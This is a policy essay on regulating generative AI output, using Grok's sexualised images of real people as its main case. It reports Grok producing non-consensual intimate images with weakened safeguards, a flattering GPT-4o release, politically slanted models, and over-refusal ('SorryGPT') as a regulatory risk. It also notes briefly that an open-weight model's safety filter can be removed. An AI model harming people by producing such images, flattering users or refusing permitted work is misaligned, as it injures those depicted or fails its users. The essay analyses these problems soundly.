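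The ban also leaves out many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok. It does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are hidden and they are not engaged in sexual activity. A company may therefore offer a tool that puts a stranger in an ordinary bikini without breaking this law. Exposed buttocks and female breasts count as intimate parts, so a request for a bikini made of dental floss would probably produce a forbidden image.

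The UK relies more on criminal law. Possessing a CSA image generator is an offence there, so police can act against someone who keeps such a model at home and never offers it to anyone. The EU ban does not cover that case. In December 2025 the UK government announced plans to make it a crime to create or supply nudification tools. The threat of prison may deter people who could avoid paying a fine by abandoning the company that owes it. But prosecutors have to meet a higher standard of proof, and an offence aimed at nudification tools would be hard to apply to a general image editor with weak safeguards, which the EU's second test is meant to cover.

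Some critics fear that a ban will punish developers for what other people do with their models. In April 2026, before negotiators agreed on the final text, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch argued in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable for misuse. It was particularly worried about open-source AI. The final text addresses much of this concern. Its preamble takes account of how a provider releases a system, including open-source releases, and a provider is not responsible for output that requires significant technical modification.

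What counts as significant is less clear. If switching off the filter supplied with an open-weight image generator is a minor change, the developer cannot rely on that filter and must build safeguards into the model itself. Treating the change as minor seems the better reading, because a safeguard that anyone can remove in a minute is unreliable. But someone who trains the model further on pornography has probably modified it significantly, and responsibility should then pass to whoever offers the altered version.

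Other critics think the ban covers too little. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification tool beside a named person's biography or portrait. The ban may not apply to a gateway's owner, who does not necessarily provide or use an AI system, so Shultz and colleagues want lawmakers to extend it. Their headline figure is that one in six women members is "depicted in or associated with" such material, but only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Other matches were old search records whose content might never have existed.

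EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and added it through the wrong procedure. It also points out that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal inside the EU, so a European firm could keep selling a nudification tool abroad, including to people who use it on photographs of Europeans.

### Requiring companies to assess and reduce risk

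The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year how their services could spread illegal content or harm children, and to take reasonable measures against those risks. The duty falls on the platform, so X must address the risks from Grok's images on its site regardless of which company trained the model.

The European Commission can prove a breach of the Digital Services Act without showing that a particular image was illegal. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published by the Commission on December 3, concerns alleged failures over scam advertisements. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the tactics scammers repeatedly used, and that its countermeasures were not proportionate, reasonable and effective. As evidence, it cited the risk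 remaining largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. If it confirms these findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

The process is slow. The Commission opened proceedings in the same case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach even a preliminary finding. It began investigating Grok's role on X in January 2026, and at the same pace, it would reach preliminary findings in the second half of 2028.

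The Commission has already fined X €120 million under the DSA, but for other breaches, including misleading blue check marks. In July 2026 it approved X's plan for complying with the rules, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X is asking an EU court to annul the fine and that the US Justice Department has applied to support X. If the Commission fines X over Grok, it can therefore expect opposition from the US government as well as the company.

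In December 2026, Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the DSA mentioned Grok as a risk. She examined the legal and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have included it. One report described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as a "low risk item". X's discussion of child protection dealt mostly with children's access to the site, which does little to protect children whose pictures have been altered by adults.

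Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new bans when it has yet to enforce its existing rules vigorously. Her argument is strong for X, because the DSA already required the platform to assess risks from tools such as Grok, and it is easy to prove that a published report omits a risk. Her argument is weaker for nudification sites because, as Shultz and colleagues point out, the DSA's strictest duties cover only the largest platforms, while most intimate fakes are on small sites, often based outside the EU. The ban fills some of this gap because it applies to AI providers of any size.

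The two laws also depend on each other. Under the new regulation, the first check on an AI system built into a very large platform is the platform's own DSA risk assessment. If X can leave Grok out of its reports, that check won't cover Grok. The Commission could prevent this by deciding in the Grok case that a platform must include every AI system built into its service in its assessment.

The UK's Online Safety Act imposes similar duties on a wider range of services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a case against X on January 12, 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers X's duties to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it, and similar duties towards children. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) adds that Ofcom is asking whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant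 changes. X added its "Edit Image" button in late December, so Ofcom could compare that date with the assessment's.

Ofcom says its job is to judge whether a company took "appropriate steps" to protect people, so neither a single illegal post nor its deletion settles whether the company broke the law. If Ofcom thinks X did, it must first issue a provisional decision and let the company respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and Ofcom can also ask a court to disrupt the company's business, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*.

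The case was still open on October 14, when Ofcom said it was moving on to deciding whether X had met its duties. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography without verifying their age, which led X to change its systems to block this before any ruling. Ofcom also said X was reviewing reports of suspect content faster, as agreed, but it was still concerned about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist material.

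Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act treats an AI-generated image shared on a social network like any other post. But it does not cover a chatbot that lets users talk only to the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. In February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the Grok case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images. If a man made a fake nude in Grok's app and posted it on X, Ofcom could therefore examine how X dealt with the post but not why Grok had made the picture.

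The main objection to risk duties is that companies assess their own risks. A platform can produce a long report, rate a serious risk as low and carry on as before. Regulators can respond by checking reports against outside evidence, as Vergnolle did. This is easier in the EU, where the largest platforms have to publish their reports. In the UK, a platform has to complete a risk assessment but does not have to send it to the regulator unless asked, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement action against X (Twitter) under the Online Safety Act*.

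### Making companies pay for harm

Lawmakers can also let courts decide afterwards whether a company has to pay. On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok, including X and xAI (now called SpaceX Super Intelligence). Both states rely on consumer protection law, so they can focus on what the companies told customers and do not have to show who appears in each of several million pictures.

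AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) summarises Virginia's allegations. The state says that xAI removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". It cites Grok's published instructions, which told the model to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is under age. Virginia also alleges that X misled the public in January by announcing limits on undressing people while Grok's app and website still allowed it. The company replies that it acts against abusers, adjusts its protections as they change tactics and cooperates with the authorities. It has also filed at least three federal lawsuits against users.

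Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The penalty could be a few thousand dollars if each misleading announcement counts as one, or $250 million if the court finds 100,000 violations. The state also has to prove that the companies acted wilfully. Grok's published instructions could help prove this, since someone at the company wrote them.

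People shown in the images can bring their own claims, but they must prove more about their particular case. Vergnolle mentions a complaint accusing xAI of failing to install "industry-standard guardrails", and a separate accusation that it trained Grok on CSAM. A woman whose fake nude came from Grok's public account can show which system made it, but someone who finds a fake on an anonymous forum usually can't. Even if she identifies the app, its owner may be a shell company with no assets.

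In the US, a company may try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, under which an online service is not treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information somebody else provided. If a user uploads a fake nude to a social network, Section 230 generally protects the network from civil claims over it. The protection does not cover information the service helped to create, even "in part".

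If someone types "put her in dental floss", Grok generates the exposed skin, and Grok's developer decided which requests it would accept. This weakens the argument that the company is immune because its software is a neutral tool and the user supplied the photograph and the request. The argument is weaker still for a reply that the company's own account publishes. At a Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text that goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content. The Court decided the case without ruling on the point.

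Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue that whether Section 230 applies depends on how a system works. A chatbot that copies a paragraph from a website resembles a search engine more than one that invents an accusation does. By that reasoning, Section 230 should rarely cover a newly generated image. Virginia may also avoid much of this dispute, because the companies' statements about their own safeguards are plainly their own speech.

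Liability comes after the harm, and money does not remove a picture from the internet. Its defenders can answer that companies plan ahead. If a company expects to pay $10,000 for each fake nude and its new editing feature is likely to produce 5,000 of them, the expected cost is $50 million, which would pay for a great deal of testing. Liability deters a company only if victims can identify it and it has money to lose, so it is much more useful against xAI than against an anonymous nudification site. The threat of liability can also lead companies to refuse lawful requests.

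### Requiring approval before release

Under a licensing system, a company has to convince an authority that its AI is safe before anyone can use it. This reverses the burden of proof. The authority does not have to find victims or establish a breach, and it can refuse the licence if the evidence is poor. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licences for the most capable models to the US Senate in May 2023, although he had much wider dangers in mind than offensive content.

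Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer considered how to regulate generative AI that same year in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models*. They wanted lawmakers to concentrate on dangerous uses and not on the general model, because its developer cannot realistically analyse every use that strangers might find for it. They also feared that such a burden would favour the largest companies. They proposed three layers of rules:

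- minimum standards for all large generative models, such as transparency
- stricter duties, including risk management, for high-risk uses
- a duty for companies along the supply chain to cooperate, since the firm that uses a model may lack information that only its developer has

Hacker and colleagues made an exception for discrimination, because bias from training data is easier to correct in the data than in each later product. They also wanted to extend the DSA's moderation rules to generative systems, so that users and specialist organisations could report harmful output and the company would have to respond. Much of this proposal relies on finding faults after release, so it is an alternative to licensing.

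The EU now requires outside approval only for some "high-risk" AI systems. When the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, supervises such a system, the 2026 regulation makes it responsible for the assessment, which independent testing bodies carry out at the provider's expense. The ability to make sexual images does not by itself make an image generator high-risk. AI used in hiring is high-risk, but its providers generally check their own compliance, and the EU has postponed the rules for such systems to December 2, 2027.

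The 2026 regulation makes it easier to look for bias. An employer who wants to know whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law strictly protects. Providers and deployers may now use such data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct serious bias. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The law explicitly creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

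Approval would work best against obvious faults. Suppose an image editor complies with 10% of requests to undress someone. An examiner who makes 50 such requests, using photographs of consenting volunteers, would miss the fault about once in 200 times (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). To be 95% confident that the editor complies with fewer than one in 10,000 requests, the examiner would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even a modest inspection of X's "Edit Image" button could therefore have prevented much of the harm in January, but no inspection can guarantee that a system will never make a fake nude.

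Approval is also difficult because systems change after release. Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 came after a software update brought back old instructions, so an approval given in June would have been out of date. Requiring a new approval for every change to a system prompt would be too slow and could delay safety fixes. An authority could instead require a new test only for major changes, such as a new image model or automatic publication of output. It could also license particular functions, so that a company would need approval to edit photographs of real people but not to draw landscapes.

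A more fundamental objection to licensing text generators is that a government that approves chatbots can decide what they may say about it. China comes closest to a licensing system. Its 2023 rules require many public generative services to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and require companies to uphold "core socialist values". In the US, a court would probably strike down a licence for text on free speech grounds. This is a good reason not to license chatbots for their opinions, but a much weaker argument against inspecting whether an image editor undresses people, because the examiner does not have to judge any political view.

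Licensing also does little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded. It could keep a dangerous new model off the main websites, but only in countries that adopt the rule.

### Ordering a company to withdraw or delete a system

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as the data they wrongly collected. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to destroy facial recognition models trained on customers' pictures. Under a 2022 settlement, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms developed from children's data. The FTC must show that a company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. Many of these orders come from settlements, so courts have had little chance to decide how far the power extends.

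These orders did not concern generative systems. In 2024 the FTC barred the AI writing service Rytr from selling a tool that wrote customer reviews, but it did not require the company to destroy a model. It set the order aside in December 2025.

Deleting a model stops a company from profiting from data it should never have used. It makes most sense when the developer trained the model on illegal data, such as CSAM. When the problem is harmful output instead, deletion is often excessive. The same weights may run both a translation service and an image editor, so destroying them to stop abuse of the image editor would also take the translation service away from everyone who uses it.

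In the EU, authorities can order a provider to withdraw a system from the market or recall it. National authorities are responsible for most systems, but the AI Office is responsible when a system belongs to a very large platform, or when the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Grok on X meets the first condition, and Grok's own app appears to meet the second. Many nudification apps run on someone else's model, so national authorities would usually be responsible for them.

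The AI Office can demand access to a system, inspect a company's premises and make the company's promises legally binding. It must present its preliminary findings before deciding that a company has broken the law. It can then order the company to comply by a set date. If the company refuses, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, that would be up to about €1.4 million a day.

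The ban on nudification systems was only days old in early December 2026, so it is not yet clear how the AI Office will use these powers against them. But European regulators have already restricted generative systems under privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about a month until it made changes. In October 2025 the same authority issued a similar order against the nudification app Clothoff. These orders show that a regulator can act within days if the law lets it impose a temporary restriction before finishing its investigation.

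Binding orders are also more effective than recommendations. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that the companies behind Grok suspend its image tools, but could not compel them to do so, and they declined.

Critics usually object that withdrawing a system hurts many innocent users because of a few abusers. An authority can reduce that disruption by suspending only the harmful function, and only until the company shows test results. It has no comparable option for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

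The table below applies the five options to Grok's sexualised images of December 2025 and January 2026, as if each option had been available at the time.

| Option | Who bears the duty | Before or after harm | What someone must prove | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban | xAI, as provider | Before if xAI complies, otherwise after | Grok predictably made intimate fakes, and its safeguards were inadequate | Covers fake nudes but not ordinary bikini pictures |
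| Risk duties | X, as platform | Before in principle, though enforcement may take years | X failed to assess the risk from Grok or take reasonable measures | Strong case in the EU, since X's reports omitted Grok; the UK law did not let Ofcom investigate the separate app |
| Liability | xAI and X | After | The companies misled consumers, or their carelessness harmed a particular person | Money for states or victims, and a reason for other companies to test more |
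| Approval | xAI | Before | xAI must show that the editing feature is safe | A short test would probably have delayed the "Edit Image" button |
| Withdrawal | xAI and X | After the first victims, but before later ones | A breach, or enough evidence of one for a temporary order | Stops new images from Grok within days, but leaves existing copies online |

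## Laws aimed at the content

An authority enforcing a law aimed at content examines the picture or text itself, whichever tool produced it. Under a law aimed at a system, it examines what the system can do and how good its safeguards are. The EU's ban on nudification tools is aimed at systems. It restricts what developers may offer without safeguards, but the European Parliament and Council explain in its preamble that developers may still give a model the technical ability to generate intimate images.

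A content rule can forbid certain output, require a label on it, or demand a quality such as neutrality. Each kind of rule makes the state decide what people may express or what they must add. That power is easiest to justify when the rule defines the content by the injury it does to a particular person, such as a fake nude made without her consent. Letting officials decide whether a political statement is true or fair is hardest to justify, because they have an interest in the answer.

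### Offences for people who make or request images

In England and Wales, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A prosecutor must prove that the defendant created the image intentionally, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had consented. The defendant's motive doesn't matter, nor does whether they showed the image to anyone. It is also an offence to ask someone else to make such an image, even if nobody ever does.

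The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, by contrast, covers publishing such an image or threatening to publish it, but not merely making it. The British offence covers a man who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop, but the police are unlikely to find out about him. Cases involving children show how police usually find out about people who make such images. In October 2024, a court in Bolton sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years in prison for crimes that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. Police caught him after he offered to make such an image for an undercover officer. By December 2026, the British offence concerning adults had been in force for only ten months, too short a time to judge whether it deters anyone.

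In September 2024, after a scandal over fake nudes of schoolgirls and students in Telegram groups, South Korea's parliament made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, with a maximum sentence of three years. It also raised the maximum for making them to seven years and removed the need to prove that the maker meant to distribute them. Korean police identified 682 suspects in deepfake cases that year, of whom 548, or 80%, were teenagers. About a hundred were under 14, too young for criminal punishment.

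The Korean figures show that police can find many offenders when they make it a priority, but not that the law reduced the number of fakes, because arrests also rise when victims report more or police look harder. The offenders' ages are probably the most useful finding. A 15-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate may not know that it is a crime, so a long maximum sentence will deter him only if someone has told him about it, which schools can do more easily than courts.

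### What China forbids and how it tests compliance

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 15, 2023, apply to services offered to the public in the country. Article 4 sets a duty to uphold "core socialist values" and lists forbidden content. The list includes obscenity, violence and ethnic hatred, which many countries restrict in some form, but also content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system" and content that harms the nation's image. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report the matter. Under Article 21, authorities can issue a warning, set a deadline for corrections or suspend the service. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (Zhang, 2024) calls this a zero-risk approach and argues that no regulation can guarantee lawful output.

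In practice, Chinese officials accept some risk. A 2024 technical standard, which later became a national standard, lists 31 kinds of risk and describes how providers should test for them.

| Test | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covering the listed risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers are acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
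| Questions the model should answer | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

A model that gave unacceptable answers to 8% of the questions in the main test would still pass about 99 times in 100. The standard is therefore much less strict than Article 4, so passing does not prove that a provider has met the law.

The limit on refusing harmless questions is useful because it discourages companies from making a model safe by making it useless. But the questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, its history and the image of the country its leaders prefer. A model that refuses to discuss these subjects at all could fail the test, so the provider has to train it to discuss them in an acceptable way. The same procedure can test a filter for CSAM images or a filter for criticism of the government, so it gives no protection against a bad list of prohibited content.

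Since September 1, 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content. Providers must add a visible or audible label to material that could mislead people, and put a hidden record identifying the service in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for that record. If they find it, they tell viewers that AI generated the content. If the record is missing but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If only the platform's own detection software finds signs of AI, the platform labels it as suspected. A provider can supply a copy without the visible label if the user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep a log for at least six months.

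These three levels of certainty are more accurate than a single label, because detection software makes mistakes. The logs also make it easier to trace who made a fake. That could help a woman find out who made a sexual picture of her, but also help officials find someone who made a cartoon of a politician.

### What the EU requires people to label

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output. It doesn't set rules on which content is acceptable. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), but one duty has a later date of December 2 for older systems (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026).

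| Duty | Who must fulfil it | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in generated images, video, audio and text | Provider | August 2, 2026 for new systems, December 2, 2026 for those already on the market |
| Visibly label deepfakes | Deployer | August 2, 2026 |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | August 2, 2026 |

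Spelling checkers are exempt from marking the text they correct. A publisher can omit the label on an article if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Satire and fiction have their own disclosure rules. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the lower of the two limits applies.

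A machine-readable mark can be metadata, which is a record attached to the file, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself. Metadata is easy to read but is lost if someone takes a screenshot. To watermark text, for example, a provider can use a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word and make the model slightly favour one half. In 200 words of text without a watermark, about 100 should be favoured words. If a detector with the key counts 130, that is (130 − 100)/√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.2, standard deviations above the expected count, and the probability of such a high count by chance is below one in 10,000. Rewriting the text removes much of the pattern, and short messages contain too few words for a reliable result.

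The Act requires marks to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. A voluntary code of practice offers companies a way to comply, and more than 180 organisations had signed it when enforcement began. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code. Companies that haven't signed can expect more questions and should compare their own measures with the code.

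The guidelines also show how much the rules leave out. If the man in the earlier example posts his fake picture of a church fire in a purely personal capacity, he doesn't have to label it, because the Act does not treat him as a deployer. The social network doesn't have to label it under Article 50 either if it only hosts the picture, although the European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people detect AI content. Only the provider of the image generator has to mark the picture, and it can use a mark that nobody who sees the post will notice.

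Article 50 also applies to open-source systems, but not to a developer that publishes only a model, without the software that would make it a complete AI system. The Commission only encourages such a developer to build marking into the model. Someone who runs an open-weight image generator at home can therefore make unmarked pictures without breaking this part of the law. The rules work best for newspapers, advertisers and political parties, which are easy to identify and mostly do not want to deceive people.

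### Do labels change what people believe or share?

The best evidence on images comes from *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a study that showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-generated pictures that had circulated on social media. Some participants saw a post without a label, and others saw the same post with one of several labels. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but the size of the effect depended on the wording.

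In the first experiment, a label saying AI had generated the picture lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. A label saying someone had manipulated the content lowered it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the picture could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. The plain AI label had no significant effect in either experiment on whether people said they would share the post. In the first experiment, all three labels that did not mention AI reduced willingness to share.

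These results come from a late 2023 survey of people's intentions, and people may behave differently on a real social network. The easiest label for lawmakers to require, "AI-generated", had a weaker effect than a warning that the content is misleading. But to use that warning, someone must judge whether the content is true, a difficulty that a neutral label avoids.

For written arguments, labels may do even less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Telling readers that an expert AI had written the message did not significantly change how far their opinions moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether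 they would share it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in persuasion between messages with this label and unlabelled ones excludes more than about two points either way, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the effect.

By contrast, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made readers think a text less accurate and lowered their interest in the policy it described. As in the study by Gallegos and colleagues, the labels did not significantly change readers' support for the policy. The results on accuracy may differ partly because Gallegos and colleagues called their model an "expert", which may have offset readers' distrust of AI. They had also corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen subjects on which few people hold strong views.

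Some people are influenced by a video even when they accept that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5% judged him guilty on the basis of the video. When a warning told people beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, 47.1% still did. For a second video, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat, the figure was 87.5% without a warning and 56% with one. Half of the people who saw the second video after a warning and agreed that it was fake still relied on it.

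The groups were small. The figure of 47.1% comes from only 34 people, so the margin of error is about 17 percentage points, although an earlier experiment with the same deepfake and warning produced a similar result, 53.3% of 75 people. Clark and Lewandowsky also acknowledge that participants may have found it unclear what counts as evidence about an invented person in an invented scenario. People who believe that the official in the story took a bribe would not necessarily believe the same of a real person. But the same pattern appeared in three experiments, so a warning probably reduces a deepfake's influence without eliminating it.

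Wrongly warning people that a real video is fake also does harm. When the researchers told people that a genuine video of the official was a deepfake, the share who judged him guilty based on it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A guilty politician could benefit from such a mistake, or could himself falsely claim that a real video is fake. Platforms should therefore label a video as fake only when they have good evidence.

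Transparency rules do little for the victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). A label is meant to correct a false belief, but a fake nude can humiliate a woman even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Her colleagues may share it because they find it funny or exciting, and an "AI-generated" label would not stop them. Much of this material also appears on forums that advertise it as fake. A machine-readable mark could help an investigator identify the generator and ask its operator for the user's details, provided the offender used a service that marks its output and did not remove the mark. But the victim needs someone to prevent or remove the picture. European Commission guidelines confirm that meeting the transparency rules does not make unlawful output lawful.

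### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has tried to influence content through its own purchasing. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not limit what companies may offer the public.

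In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued guidance telling them to put the order's principles into their contracts for language models and to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026. A company can show that it complies by disclosing documents such as its usage policy and a description of the model, without handing over the weights. If an agency ends a contract because the company broke the principles, the order makes the company liable for the cost of decommissioning the system.

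The first argument for the order is that the government is a buyer. A private company may choose a chatbot that doesn't lecture its customers, and a tax office has at least as good a reason to do so, because it serves people of every political view. Slanted output is also a real problem. The order cites an AI model, apparently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of historical figures. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) notes that several studies found a left-leaning slant in language models, whereas researchers had found no evidence for the similar accusation that social media companies were biased against conservatives.

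Critics object that the order is itself partisan. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favour, and names no conservative equivalent. An official could use it against a model that describes discrimination accurately and ignore one that plays it down. The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic also showed that there is no agreed measure of neutrality, and Appel points out that results can change with the wording of the prompt. Companies usually sell much the same model to everyone, so if a developer changes its main product to protect a federal contract, the government will have influenced what the public reads without passing a law.

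That last objection may matter in court. In a 2013 case about funding for organisations that fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use it to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A condition that applies only to the version of a model an agency uses is therefore easier to defend than one that affects a company's public chatbot. Agencies would also have a stronger case if they published their test questions, paired each with a version that reverses the political side, and rejected a model only for failing that test.

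### What US courts have decided about deepfake laws

The First Amendment makes it difficult for American lawmakers to ban content. It does not protect speech that meets the legal tests for obscenity or incitement, but speech does not lose protection merely because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have received military medals. When a law restricts protected speech because of what it says, the government normally has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

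California's attempt to stop election deepfakes failed this test. In 2024, Christopher Kohls published a parody of a campaign advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. California soon passed AB 2839, a law against materially deceptive election content. It required parodies to carry a label in letters as large as the biggest text in the video, and Kohls said this label would fill his whole screen. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He thought candidates could answer a misleading video with speech of their own. He left in place only a narrow requirement for labels on audio recordings.

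In August 2025, Mendez struck down AB 2839. He also struck down a related law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, ruling that it conflicted with Section 230's protection for online services. In January 2026, a federal judge struck down Hawaii's law on election deepfakes after the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged it.

In January 2025 a judge refused to suspend a similar law in Minnesota, for reasons largely unrelated to whether it is constitutional. Kohls, who labels his videos as parody, had not shown that the law threatened him, and the other plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long to sue. X filed a separate challenge to the law that April.

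The California and Hawaii rulings don't imply that laws on intimate images will fail, because they concern politicians, about whom Americans have especially broad freedom to speak. In 2019 and 2020, the highest courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota upheld laws against sharing genuine intimate pictures without consent, largely because those laws protect privacy. A defendant could argue that a fake nude reveals nothing private, because the body is invented. The better answer is that the injury comes from using a recognisable person sexually against her will. A rebuttal also helps her much less than it helps a candidate. Harris could tell voters that she never said those words, but a teacher who tells her pupils that a nude picture is fake draws more attention to it.

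Lawmakers who want a rule to survive in court should define the harm narrowly. Little satire would be at risk from a ban on realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, but a ban on "deceptive" political content would cover many jokes, and the officials enforcing it may be the subject of those jokes.

### Could competition do the work instead?

Zhang argues that competition between sources of information handles many content risks better than prohibition does. Chatbot companies compete for users, who can easily switch to another service. If one chatbot produces bigotry or falsehoods, its users will leave, so the company has a reason to improve it without a government order. New companies can enter the market because they can train on public data and don't need millions of users first.

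Chatbots also compete with newspapers, websites and search engines. People can compare an answer with other sources, and some research suggests they are already sceptical of AI-written news. Zhang assumes only that there are enough careful people to put pressure on the companies.

Under a prohibition, new companies may be unable to afford compliance, which would leave the market to the largest ones. Those companies may make their models refuse so many requests that ChatGPT turns into what Zhang calls "SorryGPT". Zhang cites as a precedent the fairness doctrine, which required US broadcasters to present controversial issues in a balanced way. Regulators repealed it in 1987, when people had far more stations to choose from. Zhang would also reject licences, compulsory filtering of training data and duties to respond to complaints, but supports transparency, ways to trace AI content, and audits.

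One objection is that people may come to trust a good chatbot so much that they stop checking it. Zhang replies that trust in a good product is not a problem, and that critical users will leave if the quality falls. This reply is persuasive for errors that users can notice, but weaker for a slight political slant or a prejudice against a dialect, which appears only across thousands of answers. Users may also like a fault they can notice, as they did in OpenAI's trial of a flattering version of GPT-4o that the company later had to withdraw.

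The argument depends most on the assumption that the people a product harms are the people who choose it. This is roughly true when someone gets a wrong answer about history, but false when an employer gives a job applicant's CV to a biased model, because the employer chose the model and may never notice the bias. It is also false for fake nudes, where the customer gets what he wanted and the victim is someone else.

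Competition can make matters worse. Nudification apps attract users by blocking fewer requests than mainstream services, and Virginia alleges that xAI weakened Grok's safeguards to do the same. The events around Grok make it much harder to maintain Zhang's view, written in early 2024, that there was no evidence companies had an incentive to ignore the risks of their output.

Markets fail most clearly with CSAM. Buyers want the material, sellers compete to supply it, and accurate information from other sources can't repair the injury to a child whose photograph someone used. Markets can also fail to prevent harm from incitement, because a crowd outside a prayer house may act before anyone has checked a rumour. Zhang accepts that markets don't adequately protect privacy or copyright, and that lawmakers might still prohibit hate speech and deepfakes that pose significant risks. That exception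 would prohibit more hate speech than US courts would allow, but it doesn't go far enough on intimate images, because Zhang justifies it by the danger to the supply of information and not by the injury to the person shown.

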